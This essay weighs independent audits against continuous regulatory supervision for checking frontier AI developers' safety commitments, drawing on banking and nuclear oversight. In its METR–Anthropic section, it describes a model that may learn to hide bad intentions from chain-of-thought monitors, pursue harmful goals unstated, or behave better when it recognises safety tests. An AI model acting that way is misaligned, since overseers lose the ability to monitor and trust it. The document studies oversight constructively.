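# Periodic independent audit and continuous inspection as ways to verify AI developers' safety commitments

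## What has to be verified, and how audit and inspection differ

Periodic independent audit and continuous inspection are two ways to check whether companies that build powerful AI systems keep their safety promises. In a periodic audit, an outside firm examines the company against stated criteria at set intervals, often once a year, and delivers a written conclusion, as auditors do with company accounts. In continuous inspection, an overseer, usually a public regulator, monitors the company throughout and can ask for records, answers or entry at any time. Regulators oversee banks and nuclear power plants this way.

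Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Compute providers own or rent out the data centres and chips on which those models run. Both make safety commitments, which are checkable promises or legal duties about how they will manage serious risks. A developer usually publishes its promises in a safety framework, which lists the dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The usual dangers are help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and loss of human control over the system.

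*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published a safety framework by May 2025. It is harder to find out whether the companies follow them. The staff who carry out a framework know, but customers, governments and rival companies do not, and the company's own directors and other employees mostly do not either.

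### Three commitments and the evidence for them

Suppose a developer promises to test each new model before release for dangerous capabilities, such as writing working attacks on computer systems. The evidence that it kept this promise is the test results, the logs that show when the test ran and on which version of the model, and the record of who approved the release and when. The version matters because developers keep many variants of a model at once, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a changed filter or a newly connected tool can alter the risk even when the underlying model stays the same. The developer holds all of this evidence. An outsider can test the product once it is on sale, but that won't show whether anyone tested it beforehand or how hard they tried.

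A promise to keep model weights secure requires different evidence. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A verifier would want to see who has access, logs of large data transfers, the results of hired break-in attempts, and the locks and guards at the data centre. The compute provider, or a customer who runs a private copy, may hold some of this evidence. It can't rule out a theft, since a skilled thief may leave no trace, so the verifier ends up judging the defences. A verifier can easily check the wrong ones, because a company can guard its public service well and leave its training systems exposed. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

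Another commitment is to report serious incidents within a deadline. To check it, someone has to establish when the deadline began to run by finding the first alert from a monitoring system, or the first message in which an employee raised the problem, and comparing its time with the time of the report. The authority that receives reports has only the report itself. If a company never reports an incident, the authority may have nothing at all, unless a victim or a customer noticed. Interviews with staff can fill the gap, though Homewood and colleagues list reasons why staff might withhold information: fear of retaliation, loyalty to colleagues, money, and worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement.

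The three kinds of evidence also differ in how well they last. An auditor who arrives six months after the fact can still rerun a capability test if the developer stored the model. To check the access controls from that time, the auditor has to rely on whatever logs the company chose to keep. If two managers agreed in conversation to wait a week before calling something an incident, there may be no record of it.

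### Following a framework and having a good one

A compliance review checks whether a company follows its own framework, while an adequacy review checks whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, is good enough to control the risk. A developer that promises to give every new model a multiple-choice biology exam, and always does so, passes a compliance review. An adequacy review would examine whether the exam would catch a model that could help someone make a pathogen, which takes expertise in biology more than in accounting. A company can also have an excellent framework but fail a compliance review because it ignored the framework before a launch.

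The wording of many commitments makes compliance hard to verify. Homewood and colleagues cite OpenAI's first framework, which described its own risk thresholds as "speculative", and a clause in Anthropic's under which the company "may also solicit external expert input". Anthropic cannot breach that clause, because it permits consultation without requiring it. One remedy is to break each commitment into controls, which are specific steps that a reviewer can mark yes or no. If the aim is to keep a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) accurate after release, the controls might be two named staff who monitor it, a quarterly review of threats, and a meeting after each new version. The reviewer then tests a random sample of controls. This makes compliance measurable, but the controls cost money to design, and rigid ones can slow a company's response to a new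 danger. Passing every control also doesn't show that the safety case is correct.

Public documents cannot settle either question. The main public source on compliance is the system card, the report a developer publishes alongside a model. Brundage and colleagues found that these cards often omit the methods behind a test and sometimes do not name the outside evaluators. The cards are also the company's own account of what it did. If a company shares its organisation charts and board minutes, a reviewer can see who was responsible for a decision, but needs logs, tickets and interviews to learn what those people did. Homewood and colleagues rate most of these sources as medium or high in confidentiality.

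The gap is wider for adequacy. A reviewer needs to know which attacks the developer considered and how its safeguards work, and developers withhold much of this. Sometimes they have good reason, because a detailed account of how a model might help with a chemical weapon could help someone build one. Developers also use some models only internally, so the public can't examine them. Developers could publish more than they do, which would help, but someone would still have to see the private material and report on it in a way that others can trust.

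### The vocabulary

ISO/IEC's international vocabulary standard, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines an audit as gathering information about something and judging objectively how far it meets specified requirements. Someone must set those requirements before the audit begins. The standard defines inspection as examining something and judging whether it meets detailed requirements or, on the basis of professional judgement, general ones. The two definitions overlap a good deal, but in regulation the activities differ in the right of access. An inspector can enter premises, demand access to systems or records, and examine them at first hand, whereas an auditor commonly works under a contract with the company.

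Verification means confirming that a particular claim is true. Evaluation, as Brundage and colleagues use the word, covers any measurement or analysis of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Testing whether a model can design a cyberattack is evaluation, while checking that the company ran the test on the date it gave is verification. An audit can include both. Homewood and colleagues prefer the term "review" when the company set the standard itself, and keep "audit" for more formal work that typically gives more assurance.

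Supervision is broader than audit or inspection. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes it as the combination of powers to gather information and discretion over how to use it. A supervisor can read internal documents, sit in on meetings and question employees at any level, then respond with anything from informal advice to an order that delays a product. Inspection is one of the supervisor's tools, and under continuous supervision the relationship between supervisor and developer is ongoing.

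A licence is permission without which an activity is unlawful. Under the scheme Wills describes, a legislature would forbid companies to train models above some threshold of computing power unless they submit to supervision, and in an extreme case the supervisor could take away a company's licence. A country could also supervise companies without licensing them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal, treated enforcement by a supervisory authority and a licensing regime as separate options. Accreditation is official recognition that an assessor is competent.

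### Five choices inside each name

Periodic independent audit and continuous inspection each involve five choices: who checks, who appoints and pays the checker, how often the checker looks, what the checker may demand, and what happens after a bad finding. Four existing arrangements show how widely these choices can vary.

| | Who checks | Who appoints and pays | How often | What they may demand | What follows a bad finding |
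|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly financial audit | Private accounting firm | The company under audit | Once a year | Accounts, supporting records, internal controls | A critical opinion, on which investors and regulators may act |
| US bank examiner | Staff of a public agency | The agency appoints; banks pay fees | Full examination every 12 to 18 months; permanent teams at larger banks | Almost any document; interviews with staff | An observation, a demand for correction, or enforcement |
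| Resident nuclear inspector (US) | Staff of a public agency | The agency appoints; the plant supplies an office | Daily | The same access as plant employees, without announcement | Correction by the plant; enforcement if serious |
| Pre-release model evaluation | Specialist organisation or government institute | The developer invites, and sometimes pays | Around some major releases | What the developer agrees to share | The developer decides |

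These choices can be combined in different ways. A public overseer can work periodically, continuously or both. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, carries out a full on-site review of each bank only once per supervisory cycle, generally every 12 to 18 months, according to its *Examinations Overview*. It has also kept resident teams full-time at large and midsize banks (OCC 2008). Private bodies can monitor continuously too. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* gives the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that runs automated checks on all transactions in US securities markets. The essay describes continuousness as a spectrum, from examinations tied to single events up to daily reports, and treats an inspector's desk inside the company as optional.

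Independence is not clear-cut either. Under ISO/IEC's standard, a check still counts as the company's own, or "first-party", if an outside body performs it on the company's behalf and under its control, so hiring an outsider is not enough. Industry funding, however, does not by itself give industry control. Fees from banks commonly fund bank supervisors. The US rule on nuclear inspections, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the plant to give inspectors a rent-free office, with heating and janitors, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chooses the inspectors. It assigns at least two to each site and says that none may stay longer than seven years.

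Checkers differ most in what they may demand. One nuclear rule gives resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access" and bars plant staff from warning colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling Of Highly Sensitive Examination Information* explains that, under a statement regulators issued in July 2026, banks have some say over how examiners handle very sensitive files but cannot simply refuse to show them. By contrast, at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators of AI models had only an ordinary user's access, and the few with more had it through private contracts.

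The consequences of a finding vary almost as much. Under a rule that two US bank regulators completed in August 2026, a bank need not act on an examiner's "observation" but must act on a "matter requiring attention", and an "unsafe or unsound practice" can lead to formal enforcement, according to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision on Material Financial Risks*. In the voluntary reviews that Homewood and colleagues describe, the company decides whether a failure will delay a launch.

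Advocates of periodic audit and continuous inspection disagree about frequency less than the names suggest. Brundage and colleagues, who argue for private auditors, also want automated monitoring between audits and fresh reviews after major changes. They grade audits by how much the auditor takes on trust, and their higher grades involve engagements that last for years. Advocates of supervision build on periodic reports and audits and add occasional deep examinations. The main open question about timing is a factual one about how quickly a finding goes out of date.

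Proposals differ on who should do the checking. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight, partly because governments struggle to hire and keep experts, and partly to avoid giving one institution all the power over AI. Wills wants public servants to do the work and build up expertise by doing it.

The main dispute, though, is about legal power, which covers the last two of the five choices: whether the checker can obtain evidence that the company would rather withhold, and whether it can make the company stop. A statute could give a private auditor a right to evidence, or fail to give a supervisor one. How the checker is appointed and paid matters almost as much, because a checker who depends on the company's goodwill may never use its powers. An auditor might fear losing the client, and a supervisor's staff might hope for a better-paid job at the company.

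## The case for periodic audits by independent firms

Most of the case for private auditors comes from two papers with authors in common, including Miles Brundage. The longer one is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, and the other is the paper on compliance reviews by Homewood and colleagues. Brundage once led policy work at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Kahn (2026) reported its launch in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says the nonprofit plans some pilot audits but does not mainly intend to be an auditor itself.

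Both papers start from the conflict of interest a developer faces when it judges whether its model is safe enough to release while racing to release it. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a launch date. Even without pressure, people who have worked closely together for months tend to share blind spots. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers had missed and then fixed. These institutes are public bodies, however, so their record supports outside scrutiny in general more than private auditing.

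### Why private firms

An audit of a frontier developer needs people who can extract dangerous knowledge from a model, people who can break into a network, and people who can work out from interviews who really decides on a launch. Brundage and colleagues argue that private firms can pay such people more than most governments can. A lead auditor can also bring in specialists for each part of the job.

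No existing type of firm has all the skills these audits require, though. Homewood and colleagues compared six types, from law firms to security testers. The big accounting firms know how to run a compliance review and keep information confidential, but know little about frontier AI. Specialist testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but as of 2025 had never carried out a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a fairly ambitious company should hire both an accounting firm and a specialist testing organisation.

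One audit report can also serve customers, insurers and investors at once. A hospital that wants to buy an AI system can't examine the developer's safeguards, and it would be wasteful for every hospital to try, but they can all use a report by someone who has seen the private evidence. Without such reports, Brundage and colleagues argue, careful developers are at a disadvantage, because a careless rival can make the same safety claims at lower cost. Rival developers would read the reports too. Some safety frameworks define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released, so evidence that one company keeps its promises could make others less inclined to rush.

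Audits may bring some benefit before anyone writes a report. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees did better work when they expected an audit, and note that staff sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. Staff also have reasons to stay silent, and nobody knows whether those at an AI company would be more likely to speak up or say nothing.

The last argument is that if private firms do the examining, a government does not need to build a large technical agency before audits can start. Brundage and colleagues add that private auditors would make politically motivated investigations less likely. Such auditors might also be acceptable to two rival governments that would never admit each other's inspectors. Brundage and colleagues still want governments to set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones, through a body like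 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the nonprofit that inspects the auditors of US listed companies. The proposal reduces the need for public expertise, but the oversight body would still need enough to recognise a bad audit.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose a developer says that safeguards stop its new model from helping with cyberattacks, and it hires an auditor to check. They first agree in a contract which risks, model versions and parts of the company the audit will cover. The auditor records anything left out and why. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope later, since the important question may only become apparent halfway through.

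The auditor next sets the criteria for what would count as enough evidence. These can come from the law, technical standards and the company's own framework. Writing down the tests and pass marks before seeing any results, as medical researchers do when they register a trial, helps prevent anyone from changing them to fit the results.

The auditor then needs access. Staff might work on monitored laptops or in a room at the company's offices, under a confidentiality agreement. The arrangement has to prevent the company from watching the tests and training the model to pass them, and it has to prevent the company's secrets from leaking. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach data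 belonging to the bank Capital One.

Once access is settled, the auditor reads documents such as organisation charts, emails and incident reports, and interviews staff to check whether the documents match what happens in practice. If the framework gives a safety lead the power to block a launch, the auditor can ask that person whether they have ever tried to, and ask an engineer on the product team what happened.

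After that the auditor checks some of the work directly. It can rerun a sample of the company's own safety tests. If the company reported that the model failed 95 per cent of hacking tasks and the auditor finds that it failed only 70 per cent, someone has to explain the difference. The auditor should also confirm that the model under test is the one customers use. It can also pick past launches at random and trace each through the logs, from the first test to the final approval. Random choice matters because a company that picks the examples will naturally pick its tidiest ones.

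The auditor then writes draft findings and shows them to the company, which can correct factual errors and supply evidence the auditor missed. But the company can also use this stage to bargain over the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want the final record to include the company's objections and the auditor's answers, with arbitration for disputes the two sides can't settle.

The finished report gives the audit's scope, reasoning and conclusions, the level of confidence the conclusions deserve, and any recommendations. The company's board sees the full report, and the public gets a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair. If the company withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should assume the worst about it, as accountants may when a client withholds records.

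### A real example: METR and Anthropic in 2025

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2025 it reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic was not required to produce the report. The company's announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, describes the exercise as practice for rules it might later impose on itself.

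METR reviewed Anthropic's report over about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic showed the reviewers the full, unredacted report and a critique of it by another internal team. It also supplied sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 fell below the company's danger threshold for autonomy.

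The reviewers sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions their judgement would depend on. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model during training for what it wrote in its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. If a developer punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and anyone who monitors its reasoning will see nothing wrong. Anthropic first replied that such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is good evidence for outside review, because an outsider's follow-up questions led Anthropic to discover that it had got a fact about its own training wrong, or at least stated it too confidently.

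METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was very low but disagreed with some of the reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR's reviewers thought the model might pursue a harmful goal by something like instinct, without ever stating it in its reasoning, and might behave better in safety tests because it recognised them as tests. They did not think these doubts changed the conclusion, partly because the model was too limited to do much harm. Their final review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and seventeen in an earlier version, because Anthropic had addressed many of the criticisms. They also compared the full report with the public one and judged the redactions reasonable.

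There was a good deal that METR could not check. Anthropic supplied estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. These helped to show that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap, but METR could not confirm them. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers. Anthropic invited volunteers, but by publication METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account roughly matched the company's. The checklist answers are not public. Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic also had the right to examine the review before publication, though it changed nothing.

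Compared with the full set of steps, the review covered documents and questions well but did little direct checking. The reviewers read data that Anthropic had chosen, and they don't mention sampling logs at random or re-running the company's tests. They wrote afterwards that they had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that their methods would not work against a developer that set out to game the review.

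### How a correct finding can mislead

An audit can be right about what it examined and still give the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds.

*Portfolio blindness* happens when an auditor examines one of a company's models and readers draw conclusions about all of them. A public chatbot may have excellent safeguards while an internal research model, with fewer filters and wider permissions, has hardly any. Companies tend to submit their best-known product for audit, and it is often the safest.

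*Configuration drift* is a mismatch between the system the auditor tested and the one in use. The company may have set up a special version for the test, or it may start sending some users' requests to a cheaper model the week after the audit.

The third kind is called *non-compositional safety*, which means that safe parts don't always add up to a safe whole. A model may refuse to write a complete cyberattack but still write five harmless-looking pieces of code, in five separate conversations, that the user then assembles into one. A model with alarming abilities can also be fairly safe inside a system that monitors it closely, so testing the model alone may exaggerate the danger.

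*Boundary mismatch* concerns security. An auditor might praise the public service's defences without examining the servers that store the model's weights.

The proposed remedy is to audit the whole company, including all its models, its computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and how its people make decisions. Brundage made the same argument in an interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). There has been at least one attempt at such an audit. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot that assessed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI for the risks of AI agents that they use internally.

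A wider audit is difficult because the auditor has to know what there is to examine. Testing a model that the company has listed is easy enough, but it is very hard to show that the company has no unlisted models. Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone who walks out of a data centre with model weights on a USB stick. An audit of ordinary depth would probably miss this.

### Four levels of assurance

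Because audits differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose labeling each one with one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much the auditors take on trust. The dates and costs below are their January 2026 estimates, and they describe the costs as highly uncertain.

| | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
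| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of the model's workings, full safety documents, staff in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; undeclared training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
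| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, automated monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undeclared training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced visits, several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

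At AAL-1, the auditor mostly believes what the company says. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week test found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That is useful, but a determined attacker may have more than three weeks. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review among the first audits at this level, though they concede that some other professions would not call such work an audit.

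An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It might report that it repeated the company's tests, got the same results, and confirmed that the company followed its approval process for one release. It still assumes that the parts it sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it.

The two higher levels are meant to remove the need for that last assumption. At AAL-3, the auditor could say that it sees every major training run as it happens, and that the company's records of computing power rule out an undeclared run above an agreed size. A very suspicious reader could still object that someone might have tampered with the monitoring. AAL-4 is meant to answer that objection by extending the checks to the chips, some of which the auditors would take apart to look for tampering. It is designed with an agreement between the United States and China in mind, in which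 each side would expect the other to cheat.

The proposal uses the levels to match the cost of an audit to the risk. It recommends AAL-1 for every frontier developer and, in the near term, AAL-2 for those closest to the leading edge. It leaves open which developers should move to higher levels and when. It also suggests auditing different parts of a company on different timetables, since a company's management changes more slowly than its software.

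The table also shows a limit of the case for periodic audits. In January 2026 the authors considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, and their dates for both assumed large investments soon. The audits they recommend for now can catch mistakes, carelessness and some selective reporting. The authors acknowledge that these audits cannot be expected to catch a company that lies with any skill, and add that audits in other industries have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. Whether that matters depends on what one thinks is likely to go wrong, since a cheap audit can find a mistake like the one Anthropic made about its training but not a secret training run.

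### Is there anything to audit against?

AI auditors lack the detailed rules that accountants have for what a company's books should look like and how to check them. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, raised this objection to a state bill that would require audits, arguing that the bill includes no defined audit method, no way to certify auditors and no plan for developing a standard. Illinois has since passed a law that requires yearly audits from 2028 in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It is unclear whether any standards for auditing AI developers are generally accepted.

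Supporters of audits mostly accept this point. Brundage and colleagues write that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist. They think auditors, developers and standards bodies should develop them, but that audits should not wait until they do. The history of financial auditing gives this view some support. Modern auditing grew up in the nineteenth century, when foreign investors were putting money into American railways, but the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, dates only from 2002. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also accepts that audit methods need strengthening. It suggests that the Illinois agency in charge could publish guidance on what an adequate audit involves, and that other states should go further and define an adequate safety framework.

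The objection has much less force against a compliance review, because the developer's own promise is the standard. If a developer has promised to test every model before release, an auditor can check whether it did. Homewood and colleagues offer ways to check vaguer promises, such as grading each of the company's processes for maturity. A developer that has promised to forecast when its models will become dangerous would get the lowest grade if it rarely makes forecasts. It would get a middle grade, normally enough to pass, if it makes them regularly and managers use them.

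An adequacy review is harder, because someone has to decide how much risk is too much. METR's 2025 review shows that a skilled reviewer can do useful work without an official limit. For each of Anthropic's claims, METR judged whether the reasoning was sound, whether the evidence was sufficient, and whether it agreed with the claim. It then graded each disagreement by whether it threatened the overall conclusion. But another reviewer might have graded the same disagreements more harshly. Brundage and colleagues propose measuring how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Without that measurement, readers can't tell how much a verdict depends on the choice of auditor.

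A detailed standard could soon be out of date, because standards often take years to revise while AI models change in months. Companies also tend to aim at whatever an auditor measures, so a fixed list of tests could reward developers for preparing for last year's dangers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standards that fix the goals of an audit and leave its methods open. This would give auditors a lot of discretion, so the quality of their audits would depend heavily on the body that supervises them.

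### Credit that a company has not earned

A clean report can also make people trust a company more than they should, as Homewood and colleagues warn. This could happen under the least demanding version of their own proposal, in which an accounting firm looks at organisation charts, board minutes and public statements, and grades the company against its framework as written, however vague the wording. The company then announces that a review took place, but it need not delay anything, whatever the reviewer found. A company with poor safety practices could do all of this, and its announcement would still sound reassuring. Homewood and colleagues reasonably present this version as a realistic first step for a company that has never had a review, but customers may not know that it is a first step.

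Brundage and colleagues answer with the assurance levels. If every report displays its level and lists what the auditor took on trust, readers can adjust how much they trust it, though this does little for people who see only the headline. Financial auditing gives some reason to doubt that readers will make this adjustment. Auditors of company accounts promise only reasonable assurance, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the public still believes an audit rules out fraud.

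The scope of a review can get lost in the same way. In 2026 METR reviewed another Anthropic risk report's section on the danger that AI might take over AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states in a footnote that its findings cover Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not Claude Mythos Preview. Someone who heard only that METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk report could easily assume the review covered the newer model too.

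Even without an audit, developers publish safety claims and many readers accept them. After METR's 2025 review, Anthropic's claims were more careful, and a list of the weak points was public. An audit whose reasoning is fully or almost fully public is unlikely to leave readers more gullible than the company's own report would have. The danger of misleading readers is greatest when the company releases only the favorable findings, and an auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to go along with that.

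Companies can also choose whether to have an audit. Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. Zvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, had the authority to request an outside review of the report but had not done so. There may have been a good reason. But as long as audits are voluntary, a company can skip the ones it expects to go badly, and the public record will look better than the company's actual practice. A legal duty like the one in Illinois would remove that choice.

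## The case for continuous supervision by a public regulator

An auditor's job ends with a report, even where the law requires audits. Advocates of public supervision want examiners to be able to change what a developer does and to keep examining it between reports. Wills makes the legal argument in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Bennett builds on it in the essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, which mainly discusses how many supervisors each company needs and how closely they should watch it.

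Supervision gives officials a lot of power, sometimes with little oversight of how they use it. Wills would therefore allow it only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could work. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. It is hard to show in advance that supervision would work, so the case relies heavily on banking and nuclear power, which already have it.

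### Why information and discretion go together

A supervisor can use its right to information without first suspecting the company of anything. A law can list the reports a company must file every quarter, but it can't list in advance the questions a supervisor will need to ask about an unusual figure in one of them. The supervisor has to choose those questions, so a broad right to information already involves discretion.

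Supervisors also need discretion over how to respond. Bennett argues that without the threat of punishment they would have no leverage, and could fully understand a disaster and still be unable to stop it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Who Can Say No?* that companies build AI systems and outside evaluators check them, but no outsider currently has the authority to stop anything. Conversely, a regulator that could block a launch but had no inside information would have to rely on press releases and rumour.

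Suppose a supervisor learns in a routine meeting that a developer has cut its testing for cyberattacks from three weeks to one. The supervisor could ask why, and might accept the answer. It could mention that other developers test for longer, or insist on the full three weeks before the next release. If the developer refused, the supervisor could delay the release. Wills expects supervisors to start with mild measures, mostly spreading good practice from one developer to another. A developer that is open with its supervisor can also hope for lighter treatment.

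The same flexibility can leave companies unsure what will satisfy the supervisor, and officials can be arbitrary or overzealous. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from an American advocacy group, would limit the strongest power, the emergency order to halt a developer's work. Such an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. This wouldn't limit informal pressure, which makes up most of a supervisor's work and which courts rarely see.

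### How the Federal Reserve watches a large bank

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) is an unusually detailed account of supervisors' daily work, written by their colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank. Smaller banks had a full examination once a year, which assessed them as of a particular date. A dedicated team followed each of the largest financial companies all year.

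In 2014 these teams had between 8 and 21 members, with an average of 12. Specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash, added about nine more people per company. (Bennett's figure of 15 to 20 people for each of the biggest banks falls between the averages with and without these specialists.) A senior officer led each team and dealt with the company's chief executive and board. The other members had their own counterparts at the company. A financial analyst, for example, regularly met the chief financial officer. Team members had to move on within five years, to keep them from adopting the company's point of view. In practice team leaders stayed for an average of only 2.3 years, which gave them little time to get to know a giant bank.

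Most of the work was routine monitoring. The teams received daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports and could use the company's internal reporting systems. They met regularly with managers, sometimes with no fixed agenda, and might ask how the managers had become comfortable with a recent decision. They often asked several people the same question, because inconsistent answers could point to a problem.

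When something looked wrong, a team could do an informal "deep dive", asking for extra data and testing a few transactions. It could also open a formal examination, with a letter of notice, a memo on scope, written findings and a closing meeting. Teams often preferred the deep dive because it was quicker. Each year they wrote a plan of what they meant to look into, which they didn't show to the company. In 2014, about 113 of the 189 full-time-equivalent staff working on the largest companies did routine monitoring and other general tasks. Another 25 worked on examinations of single companies, 21 on deep dives, and 30 on comparisons across several companies.

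Between January 2011 and November 2014, supervisors issued these companies with about 1,340 "matters requiring attention", 160 that required immediate attention, and only about 20 formal enforcement actions. The Federal Reserve publishes most formal actions but keeps the milder ones confidential, so the public saw almost none of this pressure. Eisenbach and colleagues say that they describe the system without judging how well it works. Their account is good evidence that a public agency can watch a very complicated company all year round, but not that doing so prevents disasters. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics complained that supervisors had studied banks one by one and missed the risks between them.

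### Inspectors who live near the reactor

The NRC has about 150 resident inspectors, most of them at nuclear power plants and a few at fuel factories and construction sites. On an ordinary day an inspector might visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, watch a repair or a test of safety equipment, and check that the plant has fixed a fault it recorded. Inspectors sometimes come at night or at weekends. They hear safety complaints from plant workers and make the agency's first assessment when something goes wrong. They usually live nearby, but the agency discourages them from going to social events with plant staff. Unlike most findings about banks, their assessments are published every quarter, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*.

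Bennett thinks AI supervision would look more like bank supervision than nuclear inspection. A nuclear inspector needs to see pumps and valves, but a bank supervisor can get almost everything over a network, and British bank supervisors tend not to keep permanent desks at the banks. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's teams for the largest companies also cut their time on site, from roughly 90 per cent of their hours over the previous decade to about 55 per cent in 2014. Remote access had improved, and the Reserve Bank wanted its analysts to share information with each other and stay independent of the companies.

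Both agencies have recently cut back. In March 2026 the nuclear commissioners voted for changes to inspections. Combined with earlier changes and a proposed cut in security inspections, these reduce routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The commissioners kept two resident inspectors at each plant. The central bank's leaders plan to shrink its supervision and regulation division from 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to a memo that Banking Dive obtained. They have also told staff to stop comparing large banks on a single issue unless senior officials approve. Price (2026) reported for Reuters that banks had long complained that such reviews were fishing expeditions.

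Wills considers it an advantage that a government can start with light supervision and increase it quickly if serious risks emerge. The cuts at the central bank show that its leaders can also reduce supervision by memo. That may be sensible for banks, but AI supervision could be reduced the same way, and companies would have strong reasons to lobby for cuts.

### What an AI supervisor would look at

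Bennett's rule of thumb is that supervisors should see whatever evidence the company's own safety team relies on, or ought to rely on, and press hardest for the evidence that matters most to the company's safety case. They would want the models' written reasoning and logs of their answers, with customers' identities removed. They would also want "helpful-only" models, versions the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, which testers use to find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Occasionally supervisors might need the training data, to check whether someone had planted corrupted examples. Bennett doubts that they would need the training algorithms, which are commercially very sensitive.

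A developer's internal monitoring system could automatically send the supervisor some of this information, such as a running count of blocked requests or security alerts, much as securities firms report every trade. But automatic feeds only work for information in a standard form, and Bennett points out that they miss the odd or subtle things that come up when a supervisor talks to people.

Supervisors would usually start with how the company manages risk, as bank supervisors do. They might ask who sees the test results before a launch, whether that person has time to read them, and what happened the last time somebody objected. If the answers didn't satisfy them, they would investigate further, for instance by trying to repeat a safety test that had produced a surprising result.

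Supervision would also cover systems the public never sees. Wills expects supervisors to learn about new capabilities before a developer announces them, and to follow how the developer uses AI in its own work. ARI would require confidential quarterly reports on how far each developer has automated its AI research and how well people still oversee that research. Developers would have to report any important change within four business days. ARI also wants a dedicated oversight team modelled on the Federal Reserve's, but it would rely mainly on scheduled reviews, with extra examinations when an incident report or a whistleblower gives cause.

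### Do AI companies meet the same conditions?

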